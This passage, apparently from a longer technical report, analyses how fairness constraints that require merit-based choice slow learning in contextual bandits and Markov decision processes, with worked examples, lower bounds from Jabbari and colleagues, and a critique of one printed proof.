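A smaller $w$ reduces the first term but increases the second. With the linear bound $m \approx d^3/w^4$, they balance at $w = (kd^3/T)^{1/5}$, and the regret is of order

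$$T^{4/5}k^{6/5}d^{3/5} + k^3$$

up to logarithms. The average loss therefore falls to a tolerance $\epsilon$ after about $k^6d^3/\epsilon^5$ rounds. This is polynomial but very long: two groups, five features and a tolerance of 0.1 give 800 million rounds.

### Reading values off a fair learner

Joseph and colleagues also proved the converse, that any fair learner with low regret can be turned into a KWIK learner. Their algorithm FairToKWIK pairs the applicant whose value it has to predict with an artificial rival. It sets the rival's payoff to each multiple of $w/2$ in turn and looks up the probabilities with which the fair learner would choose between the two. These probabilities are informative because a fair learner may favour one of the two only if that one is worth more.

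Suppose an applicant's true value is 0.63 and is compared with rivals whose payoffs run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the fair learner favours the applicant over every rival up to 0.6 and favours every rival from 0.7 upward, the applicant's value must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. If the learner still gives the applicant and the rival equal chances when the rival's payoff is 0.6 and when it is 0.7, FairToKWIK outputs "I don't know".

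The fair learner loses some reward with each such answer. FairToKWIK picks one of two tied settings at random and lets the learner play that round. The two settings are at least $w/2$ apart, so the rival's payoff differs from the applicant's by at least $w/4$ on average, and choosing between them with equal probability loses half of that. After $m$ such answers, the learner has lost at least $mw/8$ in expectation over $m$ rounds. The number of such answers therefore cannot exceed the time the fair learner needs to reduce its average loss to $w/8$. The fair learner must have a smaller $\delta$ than the KWIK learner because FairToKWIK consults it many times per round, but this usually adds only a logarithmic factor.

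Together, the two reductions show that the speed of fair learning depends on the KWIK bound. A fair learner cannot favor a good applicant until it has estimated the others' values accurately enough to justify passing them over, whereas an ordinary learner can settle on a clearly good applicant without ever determining whether the rest are equally good.

### Three features, seven wasted rounds

Under a conjunction, an applicant repays if they meet every requirement on their group's list and defaults otherwise. There are $d$ yes/no features, and the officer does not know which are on each group's list. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a college degree, a clean driving record and no previous default.

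Their unfair algorithm, ConjunctionBandit, starts by assuming that every group requires all $d$ features. If any applicants meet all the requirements still on their group's list, it picks one of them, who always repays. Otherwise it picks an applicant at random and, if that person repays, removes every feature they lacked from their group's list. It loses money only when nobody meets the listed requirements but somebody would have repaid. In such a round, it has at least a $1/k$ chance of picking someone who would repay, which removes at least one feature from a list. Each of the $k$ lists can shrink at most $d$ times, so regret is at most of order $k^2d$. The average loss reaches $\epsilon$ after about $k^2d/\epsilon$ rounds, or 800 for two groups, 20 features and a tolerance of 0.1.

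Now take $d = 3$ and two groups. Group 2 always sends an applicant with all three features, who is certain to repay whatever the list. Group 1 requires all three features, but its applicants arrive in this order:

| Round | Features of group 1's applicant | A list on which this applicant repays and all earlier ones default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no requirements |
| 2 | degree | degree |
| 3 | clean record | clean record |
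| 4 | no default | no default |
| 5 | degree, clean record | degree and clean record |
| 6 | degree, no default | degree and no default |
| 7 | clean record, no default | clean record and no default |

All seven would default. But in each round, the list in the right-hand column fits everything the officer has seen, and if that list were true, the two applicants would be equally good. A fair officer must therefore give them the same chance, except with probability $\delta$, and so loses half a repayment per round on average. ConjunctionBandit picks the safe applicant every time and loses nothing. It is unfair because it would do the same if group 1 required only a degree, in which case the applicant in round 2 would deserve an equal chance.

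With $d$ features, the same construction lasts $2^d - 1$ rounds. For 20 features, that is more than a million rounds, in which a fair officer forgoes about 524,000 repayments. For $\delta$ below $1/(2T)$, Joseph and colleagues use FairToKWIK to prove regret of order $2^d$. Their proof uses the fact that a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" to $2^d - 1$ descriptions in a row. Li and colleagues had already shown that conjunctions can require at least on the order of $2^{d/2}$ such answers, whereas a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most $d+1$ mistakes. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) compares the KWIK learner's worst case to a brute-force search for a single positive example.

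The time needed to learn depends heavily on the order in which applicants arrive. If the applicants who lack only one feature came first, each default would identify one requirement, and $d$ observed defaults would reveal the whole list. The exponential bound therefore describes the worst sequence of applicants, and an officer who sees more varied applicants may learn much sooner.

### Faster fair learning with linear payoffs

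The 800 million rounds for linear payoffs were largely due to the general-purpose reduction. RidgeFair, the chaining algorithm that Joseph and colleagues designed for linear payoffs, does not use that reduction. With a separate function for each group, its regret is of order $dk^2\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, which corresponds to about $d^2k^4/\epsilon^2$ rounds. For two groups, five features and a tolerance of 0.1, the estimate is now 40,000 rounds.

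The analysis must handle intervals that shrink at different speeds, because the officer learns more about common descriptions than rare ones. In each round, an ordinary UCB learner loses at most the width of the chosen applicant's interval, and these widths add up to about $d\sqrt{T}$ when all applicants share one function. A fair learner can lose up to the combined width of all intervals in the chain. But it picks uniformly from the chain, so the combined width is at most $k$ times the expected width of the interval it picks. Fairness thus multiplies the regret bound by at most $k$, and the learning time by $k^2$. Separate functions for $k$ groups are equivalent to one function with $dk$ features, which accounts for the other factor of $k$ in the regret.

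A better algorithm could lower the exponent of $k$ from four to three at most, because when everyone in a group has the same description, the problem reduces to the ordinary bandit problem, where $k^3$ rounds are unavoidable.

RidgeFair does not need groups when one function covers everyone. It can compare any number of applicants up to $k$ and select several of them, accepting whole chains from the top down and filling the last places at random. Selecting $m$ people per round multiplies the regret bound by $m$, so the guaranteed learning time, measured by the average loss per person selected, does not depend on $m$.

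Fair learning can be infeasible even with linear payoffs if the options form a continuum, as when a decision-maker chooses a point in a square. The best point is then a corner. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm FairGap picks uniformly at random from the whole set until the best corner's confidence interval no longer overlaps the runner-up's, and then picks that corner. If the best corner leads by $\Delta$, regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\ln T/\Delta^2$ for a given shape and noise level, so reducing average regret per round to $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(\Delta^2\epsilon)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Joseph and colleagues also prove that on some problems every fair learner must lose a constant amount per round for about $1/\Delta$ rounds.

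Fair learning fails when the available choices form a circle, because a circle has no corners. Every point has neighbours that no finite amount of data can distinguish from it, and these neighbours form a chain around the whole circle. A fair learner must therefore choose uniformly at random forever, so its average loss never shrinks. Without the fairness rule, a learner can approach the best point on the circle.

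### Applicants who arrive at random

The exponential bound for conjunctions relies on an adversary. The results of Zhang and Wang for contexts that arrive at random also cover payoffs that vary smoothly with $d$ continuous features. A number $\beta > 1$ measures the smoothness, and $\alpha \le 1$ measures how rare near ties are. Under further conditions on the regions where each arm is best, their fair algorithm has a regret bound that corresponds to about

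$$\epsilon^{-(2\beta+d)/(\beta(1+\alpha))}\ \text{rounds}$$

up to logarithms. For $\alpha\beta \le d$, this matches the best possible rate without fairness. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 32 rounds for two features and 1,000 for eight, ignoring constants. Extra features therefore lengthen learning exponentially here too, but fairness adds only logarithmic factors.

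Zhang and Wang also consider participants who manipulate the outcomes, as sellers might with ratings. A total manipulation that grows only logarithmically with $T$ can make a fixed share of all decisions unfair without changing the order of the regret, so a platform that monitors only its earnings may miss it. For linear payoffs, their robust algorithm stays fair against a total manipulation of $C$ with regret of order $\log^2T + C$, the best order any algorithm can achieve. The manipulation adds about $C/\epsilon$ rounds.

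### Merit relative to one's own group

All these rules compare applicants by their payoff to the decision-maker. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) discusses them alongside rules based on similarity and on rankings within groups. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, developed a ranking rule for cases where payoffs are not comparable, such as citation counts in different disciplines, or where past injustice has lowered one group's payoffs. They define an applicant's merit as their relative rank, the share of their own group with a lower or equal expected payoff, and a fair policy always picks the applicant with the highest rank.

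No learner can follow this policy from the start, because it must first estimate the payoff function and the distribution of payoffs in each group. Grazzi and colleagues therefore measure "fair regret", the total shortfall in rank compared with the fair policy. Their algorithm, Fair-Greedy, uses the first half of its records to estimate the linear payoff function and the second half to estimate ranks, then picks the applicant who appears to rank highest. It needs no separate exploration phase, because applicants from every group are equally likely to rank highest, so the algorithm keeps sampling all groups.

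With $K$ groups and $d$ features, fair regret over $T$ rounds is of order $K^3 + \sqrt{dT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall in rank falls to $\epsilon$ after about $K^3/\epsilon + d/\epsilon^2$ rounds. For ten groups, five features and a tolerance of ten percentile points, that is about 10,500 rounds. The cubic term comes from the early rounds, not from chaining. In those rounds, the estimated ranks are not yet accurate enough to guarantee each group at least half its equal share of the picks.

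This learning time is not comparable with the earlier ones, because Fair-Greedy may misrank people while it learns, which exact fairness would forbid, and because its target is the fair policy rather than the most profitable one. If payoffs differ between groups, its average payoff can stay below the maximum permanently. In a test on US census data, with ten candidates per round from the six largest ethnic groups and estimated income as the payoff, Fair-Greedy selected about the same percentage of candidates from each group. Two payoff-maximising algorithms selected smaller percentages from four of the groups.

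The guarantee requires applicants from different groups to be statistically independent and payoffs to vary continuously. When group membership is random, a rare group also lengthens learning. Halving the smallest group's share doubles the part of the learning time that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Grazzi and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could learn the fair policy faster.

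## Why exact fairness can take exponential time when actions have consequences

In the bandit problems, the lender meets new applicants in every round, regardless of earlier loans. Choosing uniformly is slow, but it still yields one observation of each group every $k$ rounds on average. In a Markov decision process, a learner can observe a state only by reaching it, and it may have to pick one particular action many times in a row to get there, which a learner that chooses uniformly rarely does. Jabbari and colleagues used this fact to prove that an exactly fair learner can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states.

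### A chain with one unknown reward

The example is a chain of $n$ states, $s_1$ to $s_n$, with two actions. One action moves the learner to the next state, or keeps it in $s_n$ if it is already there. The other returns it to $s_1$ from any state. Each step gives a reward of 0.5 in every state except $s_n$, where it gives $x$. The value of $x$ is either 0.5 or 1, and the learner is not given it in advance. All transitions and rewards are deterministic.

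A firm would face a similar problem if a new applicant pool became more productive only after the firm recruited there for many seasons in a row, and one season back in the familiar pool undid all the progress.

If $x = 0.5$, every state pays the same and no decision matters. Both actions have a $Q^*$ of $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so a fair learner must choose between them with equal probability forever. If $x = 1$, advancing is the better action everywhere. From state $s_i$, the learner can reach the last state in $n-i$ steps and then earn 1 per step, so

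$$V^*(s_i) = \frac{1+\gamma^{\,n-i}}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

With 21 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state is worth 5.61 and the last is worth 10. If $x = 0.5$, every state is worth 5.

Until the learner reaches $s_n$, it cannot tell which of the two chains it is in. Jabbari and colleagues make this precise by imagining the same learner on both chains with the same random numbers, so that its observations and choices are identical until it reaches $s_n$. On the chain with $x = 0.5$, it must choose uniformly, except with probability $\delta$. It must therefore do the same on the chain with $x = 1$ until it sees the reward in $s_n$.

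Even a complete map of the chain would not help a fair learner. Suppose the learner has one and knows that the last state's reward $x$ is either 0.5 or 1. Advancing loses nothing if $x = 0.5$ and gains reward if $x = 1$, so an ordinary learner goes straight to the last state in 20 steps. A fair learner is not allowed to do this, because if $x = 0.5$ it would be favouring one of two equally good actions. An ordinary learner without a map still needs only about 125 steps on average if it remembers what each action did. In each state it has an even chance of trying the wrong action first, and then it has to walk back from the start.

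### Waiting for twenty advances in a row

A learner that chooses uniformly reaches the end of the 21-state chain only when it happens to advance 20 times in succession. Let $p$ be the probability of advancing and $E_m$ the expected number of steps until the learner has made $m$ advances in a row. It must first make $m-1$ in a row and then take one more step. With probability $1-p$ that step is a return and the learner has to start again, so

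$$E_m = E_{m-1} + 1 + (1-p)E_m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad E_m = \frac{E_{m-1}+1}{p}.$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this adds up to

$$E_m = \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{p^m} = \frac{p^{-m}-1}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 1/2$ and $m = 20$, the learner needs 2,097,150 steps on average, or more than 5,700 years at one decision a day. Each further state doubles the time. If there are three actions and only one advances, $p$ falls to 1/3 and the expected time rises to 5.2 billion steps. *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) derives a variance formula for such waiting times. The formula gives a standard deviation almost as large as the mean here, so individual runs vary a great deal.

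This delay has a different cause from the cubic delay in the bandit problem, where payoffs were noisy and a fair learner needed many observations to tell neighbouring arms apart. On the chain, observing the last reward once is enough to rank the two actions in every state, and the learner spends all its time trying to reach that reward.

Choosing actions uniformly at random explores badly with or without a fairness rule. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a diver who starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, either to the left or to the right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure or a bomb, and the diver reaches it only by moving right every time, with a small penalty per move. Random moves reach the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$ per dive, so for $N = 50$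 the expected number of dives is over a quadrillion. An optimistic learner assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has checked, so it moves right wherever it knows how and learns what the chest holds within $N$ dives.

Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration: the learner takes an action because of what it will let the learner find out several steps later. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the same point with the combination lock, a classical example in which one wrong action ends the episode. There too, methods that must guess the whole sequence at once take exponential time, while optimistic methods take polynomial time. Exact fairness rules out deep exploration on the chain, because the only reason to advance is to discover the reward in the last state, and the learner may favour an action only if its $Q^*$ is higher.

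### The lower bound and its conditions

The general result, Theorem 3 of Jabbari and colleagues, is that if $\delta < 1/4$, $\gamma > 1/2$ and $\epsilon < 1/8$, every exactly fair algorithm needs

$$\mathcal{T} = \Omega(k^n)$$

steps to become $\epsilon$-optimal on some MDP with $n$ states and $k$ actions. For more than two actions, the chain has one action that advances and $k-1$ that return. Without fairness, learning time is polynomial, and in the episodic rate it doubles when the number of states doubles. Under this bound, going from 10 to 20 states with five actions multiplies the time by $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

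The proof for two actions looks at the learner after $\mathcal{T} = 2^{\,n-2f}$ steps, where

$$f = \left\lceil \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{1/3}} \right\rceil$$

depends only on the discount factor. It then has three parts.

1. The learner has probably not come near the end. To get within $f$ states of it, the learner needs about $n-f$ advances in a row. Such a run could start at any of the $2^{\,n-2f}$ steps and has a probability of about $2^{-(n-f)}$ each time, so the overall probability is at most about $2^{-f}$. Since $\gamma > 1/2$ makes $f$ at least 5, this is only a few percent.
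2. States further from the end are worth little more than half the maximum. The choice of $f$ ensures that $\gamma^f$ is at most $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, so these states are worth at most 55 percent of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of the last state when $x = 1$.
3. The optimal policy ends up in the last state and stays there. Suppose the learner even gets credit for the maximum value whenever it breaks the fairness rule or comes near the end. Its average still falls short of the optimal policy's by at least
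$$\frac{1-2^{-f}-\delta}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac12-\gamma^{f+1}\right) > \frac{0.71 \times 0.45}{1-\gamma} \approx \frac{0.32}{1-\gamma}.$$

The definition of $\epsilon$-optimality allows a shortfall of $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is below $0.25/(1-\gamma)$ when $\epsilon < 1/8$, so the learner is not yet $\epsilon$-optimal. For a fixed discount factor, $2^{\,n-2f}$ is of order $2^n$.

The conditions on $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are mild. A learner stuck in the early part of the chain collects half the achievable reward, so the theorem concerns a very coarse standard of performance. Relaxing the tolerance $\epsilon$ a little does not reduce the learning time. A larger $\delta$ does not help much either. A learner could use the allowance $\delta$ gives it by going straight to the end of the chain whenever its first three choices all happened to be returns, which occurs in one run out of eight.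 In the other seven runs, it would still have to choose uniformly.

The condition on the length of the chain is much more restrictive. The proof assumes that $n \ge 100f^2$, which requires at least 84,100 states at $\gamma = 0.9$, where $f$ is 29, and nearly nine million at $\gamma = 0.99$. As stated, the theorem therefore applies only to problems far larger than the 21-state example, and the two million steps in that example come from the waiting-time formula instead. However, the three parts of the argument seem to require only that $n$ be larger than $2f$. For a chain of 100 states at $\gamma = 0.9$, they give $2^{42}$ steps, or 4.4 trillion.

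The chain also needs a small change, because the definition of near-optimality assumes that a policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. A policy that returns from the fifth state and advances from every other state violates this assumption, since it cycles through the first five states forever if it starts in the first, but stays in the last state if it starts there. Adding a tiny chance of falling back from the last state to the first, whichever action the learner takes, fixes this. The two actions still tie everywhere when $x = 0.5$, so the argument for uniform choice still holds.

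### Allowing small differences in probability

Perhaps the rule is simply too rigid in demanding exactly equal probabilities. Approximate-choice fairness loosens it by a tolerance $\alpha$. In every round and every state, and for every pair of actions, the learner must satisfy

$$\text{if } Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a'), \text{ then } p_t(a \mid s) \ge p_t(a' \mid s) - \alpha,$$

again except with probability $\delta$. A firm with two equally good applicant pools and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 could recruit from one of them 55 percent of the time and from the other 45 percent.

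This does not remove the exponential. Theorem 4 of Jabbari and colleagues is that, for $\alpha < 1/4$ and the same conditions on $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$, an approximately choice-fair algorithm needs

$$\mathcal{T} = \Omega\!\left(\Big(\frac{k}{1+k\alpha}\Big)^{n}\right)$$

steps. The proof is the same as before, except that the learner may now advance with a probability of up to $1/2+\alpha$ when there are two actions. The definition is in fact slightly tighter. The two probabilities add up to 1 and may differ by at most $\alpha$, so the learner can advance with a probability of at most $(1+\alpha)/2$. A learner that always uses this maximum takes the following time to make 20 advances in a row:

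| Tolerance $\alpha$ | Highest probability of advancing | Expected steps | Factor for each further state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.1 million | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 346,000 | 1.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 68,000 | 1.67 |

With the looser limit from the proof, the last two waiting times would be 68,000 and about 4,200 steps. The theorem is still correct, because a bound that holds for learners with more freedom also holds for learners with less, but it understates the delay.

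A tolerance of 0.2 thus cuts the time by a factor of 30, yet a learner free to advance needs only 20 steps. With 50 advances instead of 20, the learner with a tolerance of 0.2 still needs about 309 billion steps, because every advance has a fixed chance of failing and a small preference for advancing only reduces that chance. To bring the expected time for 20 advances down to 36 steps, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.9. That would leave little of the fairness rule, since the learner could pick one of two equally good options 95 percent of the time.

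A tolerance makes more difference when there are many actions, because $k/(1+k\alpha)$ stays below $1/\alpha$ however large $k$ is. At $\alpha = 0.1$, ten actions give a factor of 5 per state and a hundred actions give about 9, compared with 10 and 100 under exact fairness. The time remains exponential in the number of states.

### How typical the chain is

The chain is an extreme case because a single return erases all progress. If the second action moved the learner back by only one state, uniform choice would produce an ordinary random walk, which takes $m(m+1)$ steps on average to get from the first state to the last when they are $m$ advances apart. For 20 advances, that is 420 steps instead of 2.1 million.

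In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) looked for structural properties that make random exploration workable. They bounded the learning time of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience, when it explores by a random walk, and examined whether these bounds are polynomial for some common benchmark problems.

Many benchmarks are much easier than the chain. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examines 155 deterministic environments. In many of them, a learner can find an optimal policy by estimating each action's expected return when all later actions are random, then picking the action with the highest estimate. It can collect the data for these estimates by choosing actions uniformly at random, which fairness permits.

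Uniform exploration also does well when only a few correct steps are needed. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) compares it with experiments designed to tell rival models of an environment apart. In four environments where two to four steps sufficed, the designed experiments were no better. Along a corridor of depth $d$, however, the yield of uniform exploration fell roughly as $2^{-d}$, leaving it behind by a factor of 256 at depth eight. Similarly, in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), uniform exploration was slightly better than a purpose-built method on a short task but struggled on one where it needed an expected 128 attempts to reach the decisive state.

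These findings make the exponential bound less worrying for many problems, but they concern the data a learner needs to find a good policy. A fair learner needs more, because it must have good evidence that an action has the higher $Q^*$ before it may favour that action. An action that looks better when later choices are random may be worse when they are optimal, and rewards in states the learner has not yet seen can also change the ranking. On a 101-state chain with $\gamma = 0.9$, the unknown reward changes the value of the first state by about 0.0001, which is enough to forbid any preference there. The theorem allows a fair learner to be slow on chains and quick elsewhere, but a learner that must be fair in every MDP cannot assume in advance that its problem is an easy one.

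A decision-maker who starts in the first state of the 101-state chain and discounts at 0.9 loses almost nothing by choosing uniformly forever, expecting 5 instead of the best policy's 5.0001. Uniform choice would therefore immediately meet the older criterion of Kearns and Singh, which requires only near-optimal value from the current state. It fails the stricter criterion, which compares the states the learner visits with those the optimal policy visits in the long run. Jabbari and colleagues note that the average value of the states a policy visits in the long run, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, equals its average reward per step. On this measure the loss is large, since uniform choice earns about 0.5 per step and the optimal policy earns 1. The exponential delay therefore matters most to someone who cares about the distant future, such as a public agency that expects to run the same programme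 for decades. On the 21-state chain, even the discounting decision-maker loses a noticeable amount, 0.61 out of 5.61.

### Whether early unfairness could be forgiven

In the 21-state chain, a learner can discover the last state's reward in twenty unfair steps. If a regulator allowed those steps, the learner could skip the other two million. Requiring fairness at every step therefore seems to make learning much longer.

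Jabbari and colleagues defend the fairness requirement on behalf of the people affected during training. They worry that a learner could use even a small exemption against a small group, and that worry applies to the chain. The 20 steps are about one in 100,000 of those a fair learner needs, but in the hiring version, the firm would disadvantage applicants from the familiar pool at every one of them.

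This defence is more persuasive for a system that keeps learning indefinitely than for one that could stop exploring after 20 decisions. Uniform choice can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If the reward is the benefit to those served, as it might be in medicine, people served during the two million steps receive half of what the last state would have offered. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a weaker rule could speed up learning and still forbid discrimination. They also ask about a stronger rule that would compare decisions across time instead of only the actions available at one moment.

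A later approach tolerates early violations under a different definition of fairness. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) compares two groups at each step of an episode, for instance by the share of each that receives a favourable decision. The gap may be wide at first. After an initial period, the average gap in episode $j$ is, with high probability, at most of order $\sqrt{SH}/j^{1/3}$ up to logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ the number of steps per episode. It therefore falls to a level $v$ after about

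$$\frac{(SH)^{3/2}}{v^3}\ \text{episodes}.$$

For 10 states, 20 steps and a gap of 0.1, that is 2.8 million episodes, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of states multiplies this by 2.8, whereas it would multiply the fair learner's time on a ten-state chain by about a thousand. The two are not directly comparable, because a learner that must treat two groups equally can still explore systematically, as long as it does so for both. Unfairness is also greater in early episodes. If the gap shrank exactly as $j^{-1/3}$, the first tenth of the episodes would account for 22 percent of the total.

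Zhang and Wang point out that on online platforms, rules based only on averages can also hide unfair treatment in situations that seldom arise. Their own rule therefore covers every round and every possible context, including those that have not yet come up. For linear payoffs, it still adds only a logarithmic factor to regret. In their model, contexts arrive at random and the learner's decisions do not affect them. Fairness at every step takes exponential time when the learner's own choices determine what it observes, or when an adversary controls this, as in the conjunctions example.

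The definition gives people only limited protection because, as Jabbari and colleagues admit, it still permits some discrimination. Even a firm that had waited the two million steps and learned that the new pool has the higher payoff could keep choosing between the pools at random. It would be fair by this definition, though never near-optimal. Jabbari and colleagues consider the rule necessary for fairness but do not claim that it is sufficient.

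The earlier result shows that merit-based fairness conflicts with learning quickly. A decision-maker who already knew $x$ could act optimally on the chain and be fair, so *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) speaks loosely when it describes the result as showing that merit-based fairness is incompatible with maximising utility. The paper's own model involves no learning. A lender knows how credit scores are distributed in two groups and how loans change them, and has to keep the groups' average scores within $\alpha$ of each other. In a single round, this can cost the lender nearly all of its profit when $\alpha$ is close to zero, even if the two groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores lose little. Consequences reduce this lender's loss from fairness because it can plan for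 them, but they make fair learning on the chain take longer because the learner still has to discover them.

For the learning problem, Jabbari and colleagues kept the fairness rule at every step but allowed a tolerance in the values of actions instead of in the probabilities of choosing them. Under this relaxation, called approximate-action fairness, their algorithm Fair-E³ learns in time polynomial in the number of states.

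## Tolerating small differences in value: how learning time grows as the tolerance shrinks

Approximate-action fairness forbids the learner to favour an action only if that action is worse by more than a tolerance $\alpha$. In every round, in every state $s$ and for every pair of actions $a$ and $a'$, the learner must satisfy

$$\text{if } Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a') + \alpha, \text{ then } p_t(a \mid s) \ge p_t(a' \mid s),$$

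except with probability $\delta$. In the earlier hiring example with $\gamma = 0.9$, switching to the new pool was worth 7.6 and staying with the familiar pool for another year was worth 7.44. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the firm may not favour the familiar pool. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, it may choose as it likes, because the gap of 0.16 is within the tolerance.

If two pools are equally good, the relaxed rule allows the firm to always recruit from the same one. Approximate-choice fairness would not allow this, since it requires equally good actions to have similar probabilities. The lower bounds for exact fairness rely on equally good actions being treated equally, and the relaxed rule drops that requirement.

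Jabbari and colleagues accept that this protects people less. In their view, the rule limits how serious a violation can be and still requires a firm to learn about each population with statistical confidence before favouring one. They consider this an improvement on current practice, in which companies know much less about applicants from under-represented groups.

Small differences can also add up over time. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the firm could stay with the familiar pool every year, because each decision to stay is only 0.16 worse than switching. It would earn 0.6 a year forever, which is worth 6 instead of 7.6. In general, a policy that gives up at most $\alpha$ at every step can end up $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. The separate requirement of near-optimality rules out such a policy when $\epsilon$ is small enough.

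### Close neighbours in the bandit problem

In the bandit problem, the tolerance means the learner doesn't have to tell neighbouring arms apart. In the earlier example of four chained groups, the officer only needs to know that no other group is better than group A by more than $\alpha$. Group A's payoff is at least 0.70 and group B's is at most 0.75, so a tolerance of 0.05 lets the officer lend to group A alone.

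A simple algorithm works for any number of arms:

1. Choose uniformly until every arm's interval has a total width of at most $\alpha$.
2. From then on, pick the arm with the highest estimate.

If the intervals are correct, the best arm's estimate is at most $\alpha/2$ too low and the chosen arm's estimate is at most $\alpha/2$ too high. The chosen arm's value is therefore within $\alpha$ of the best arm's, so the officer may favour it over every other arm.

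Narrowing an arm's interval to width $\alpha$ takes about $2\ln(2k/\delta)/\alpha^2$ observations of that arm, so the uniform phase lasts about $k/\alpha^2$ rounds, up to constants and a logarithm. This is shorter than $k^3$ when $\alpha$ is larger than $1/k$. For ten arms, a $\delta$ of 5 percent and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the full formula gives about 12,000 rounds. FairBandits needed about 125,000 rounds on the ladder of ten arms before it could separate one pair. Part of the difference is that FairBandits guarantees that its intervals hold in every round, whereas this algorithm relies on them only once.

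The chosen arm may still be worse than the best by up to $\alpha$. A learner that needs a smaller loss can narrow the intervals somewhat further, discard every arm that might be more than $\alpha$ below the best, and run an ordinary UCB rule on the rest. Optimism is then fair, since any policy that uses only actions within $\alpha$ of the best satisfies the relaxed rule. The average loss from the first round onward falls to $\epsilon$ after about

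$$\frac{k}{\alpha^2\epsilon}+\frac{k}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{rounds},$$

where the first term makes up for the losses of the uniform phase. With ten arms and both tolerances at 0.1, that is 11,000 rounds, compared with 100,000 for exact fairness, again without constants and logarithms.

When $\alpha$ is below about $1/k$, the learner can instead use FairBandits, which is exactly fair and so also satisfies the relaxed rule. This gives the cubic guarantee. The cubic lower bound does not carry over directly, because its proof relies on ties, which the relaxed rule ignores.

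### Theorem 5 and its printed proof

In an MDP, the relaxed rule can still be costly. Theorem 5 of Jabbari and colleagues covers $\delta < 1/4$, $\alpha < 1/8$ and any constant $c$ between 1/2 and 1. If $\gamma > \max(0.9, c)$ and $\epsilon < (1-e^{c-1})/16$, no algorithm that satisfies approximate-action fairness is $\epsilon$-optimal after

$$O\!\left(k^{\,c/(1-\gamma)}\right)\ \text{steps}.$$

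With two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $c = 0.9$, this bound is of order $2^{18}$, or about 262,000 steps, and it applies to tolerances $\epsilon$ below 0.006. It does not depend on the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues point out that $1/(1-\gamma)$ is usually much smaller than the number of states, so this bound is usually far smaller than the one for exact fairness. But it grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, reaching order $2^{90}$ steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

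Their proof uses the same chain as before, whose last state pays $x$, either 0.5 or 1. They give the chain

$$n = \left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/(2\alpha))}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil$$

states, so that advancing is better than returning by more than $\alpha$ in every state when $x = 1$. From this they conclude that a learner must choose the two actions with equal probability. The rest of the argument then runs much as it did for exact fairness, with $2^{cn}$ steps.

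The conclusion that the learner must choose uniformly does not seem to follow. If $x = 1$, the rule requires only that the learner advance at least as often as it returns. If $x = 0.5$, the two actions tie, and the relaxed rule does not constrain tied actions. A learner that always advances satisfies the rule in both cases and goes straight to the last state.

The rule covers every MDP, so a learner cannot assume that it is on one of these two chains. The next state might be a trap, for example, which would make advancing worse than returning. But the learner can rule this out one state at a time. In each new state, it chooses uniformly until it has tried both actions often enough to know where they lead. Once it knows that it can return from the next state, it also knows that advancing there cannot be much worse than returning at once, because every state seen so far gives the same reward.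 It can then favour advancing and move on to the next unknown state. This appears to take a number of steps polynomial in $n$, $1/\alpha$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof also has a smaller error. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula for $n$ gives 33 states, and the advantage of advancing from the first state is $\gamma^{n-1}/2 = 0.097$, slightly less than $\alpha$. Shortening the chain by one state fixes this, since the advantage is then 0.102.

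The 2017 published version of the paper has the same proof in its appendix. Jabbari (2019), in *Fairness And Feedback In Learning And Games*, repeats the theorem and the chain without a proof. Neither contains a correction, so the objection above is this report's own reading of the printed proof. The objection applies only to the proof, and a different example, also constructed for this report, supports the theorem's conclusion.

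### An example with two branches

An example forces uniform choice under the relaxed rule only if the learner cannot tell which action is better and the two actions differ in value by more than $\alpha$, whichever it is. Suppose a firm can enter one of two recruitment programmes. Each takes many seasons to complete, and only one leads to a productive applicant pool. The firm should continue if it is in the right programme, and otherwise leave immediately and start the other.

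As an MDP, this has a start state and two branches of $H$ states each. In the start state, the learner chooses a branch and moves to its first state. In every branch state, "advance" moves the learner one state further and "return" takes it back to the start, except that in the last state of a branch, "advance" keeps the learner there. One of the two last states gives a reward of 1 per step, and every other state gives 0. The learner doesn't know which one gives the reward until it reaches one of them.

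The end with reward has value $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the start, $H$ steps away, has value $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. Now suppose the learner is in the $i$-th state of a branch, before the end.

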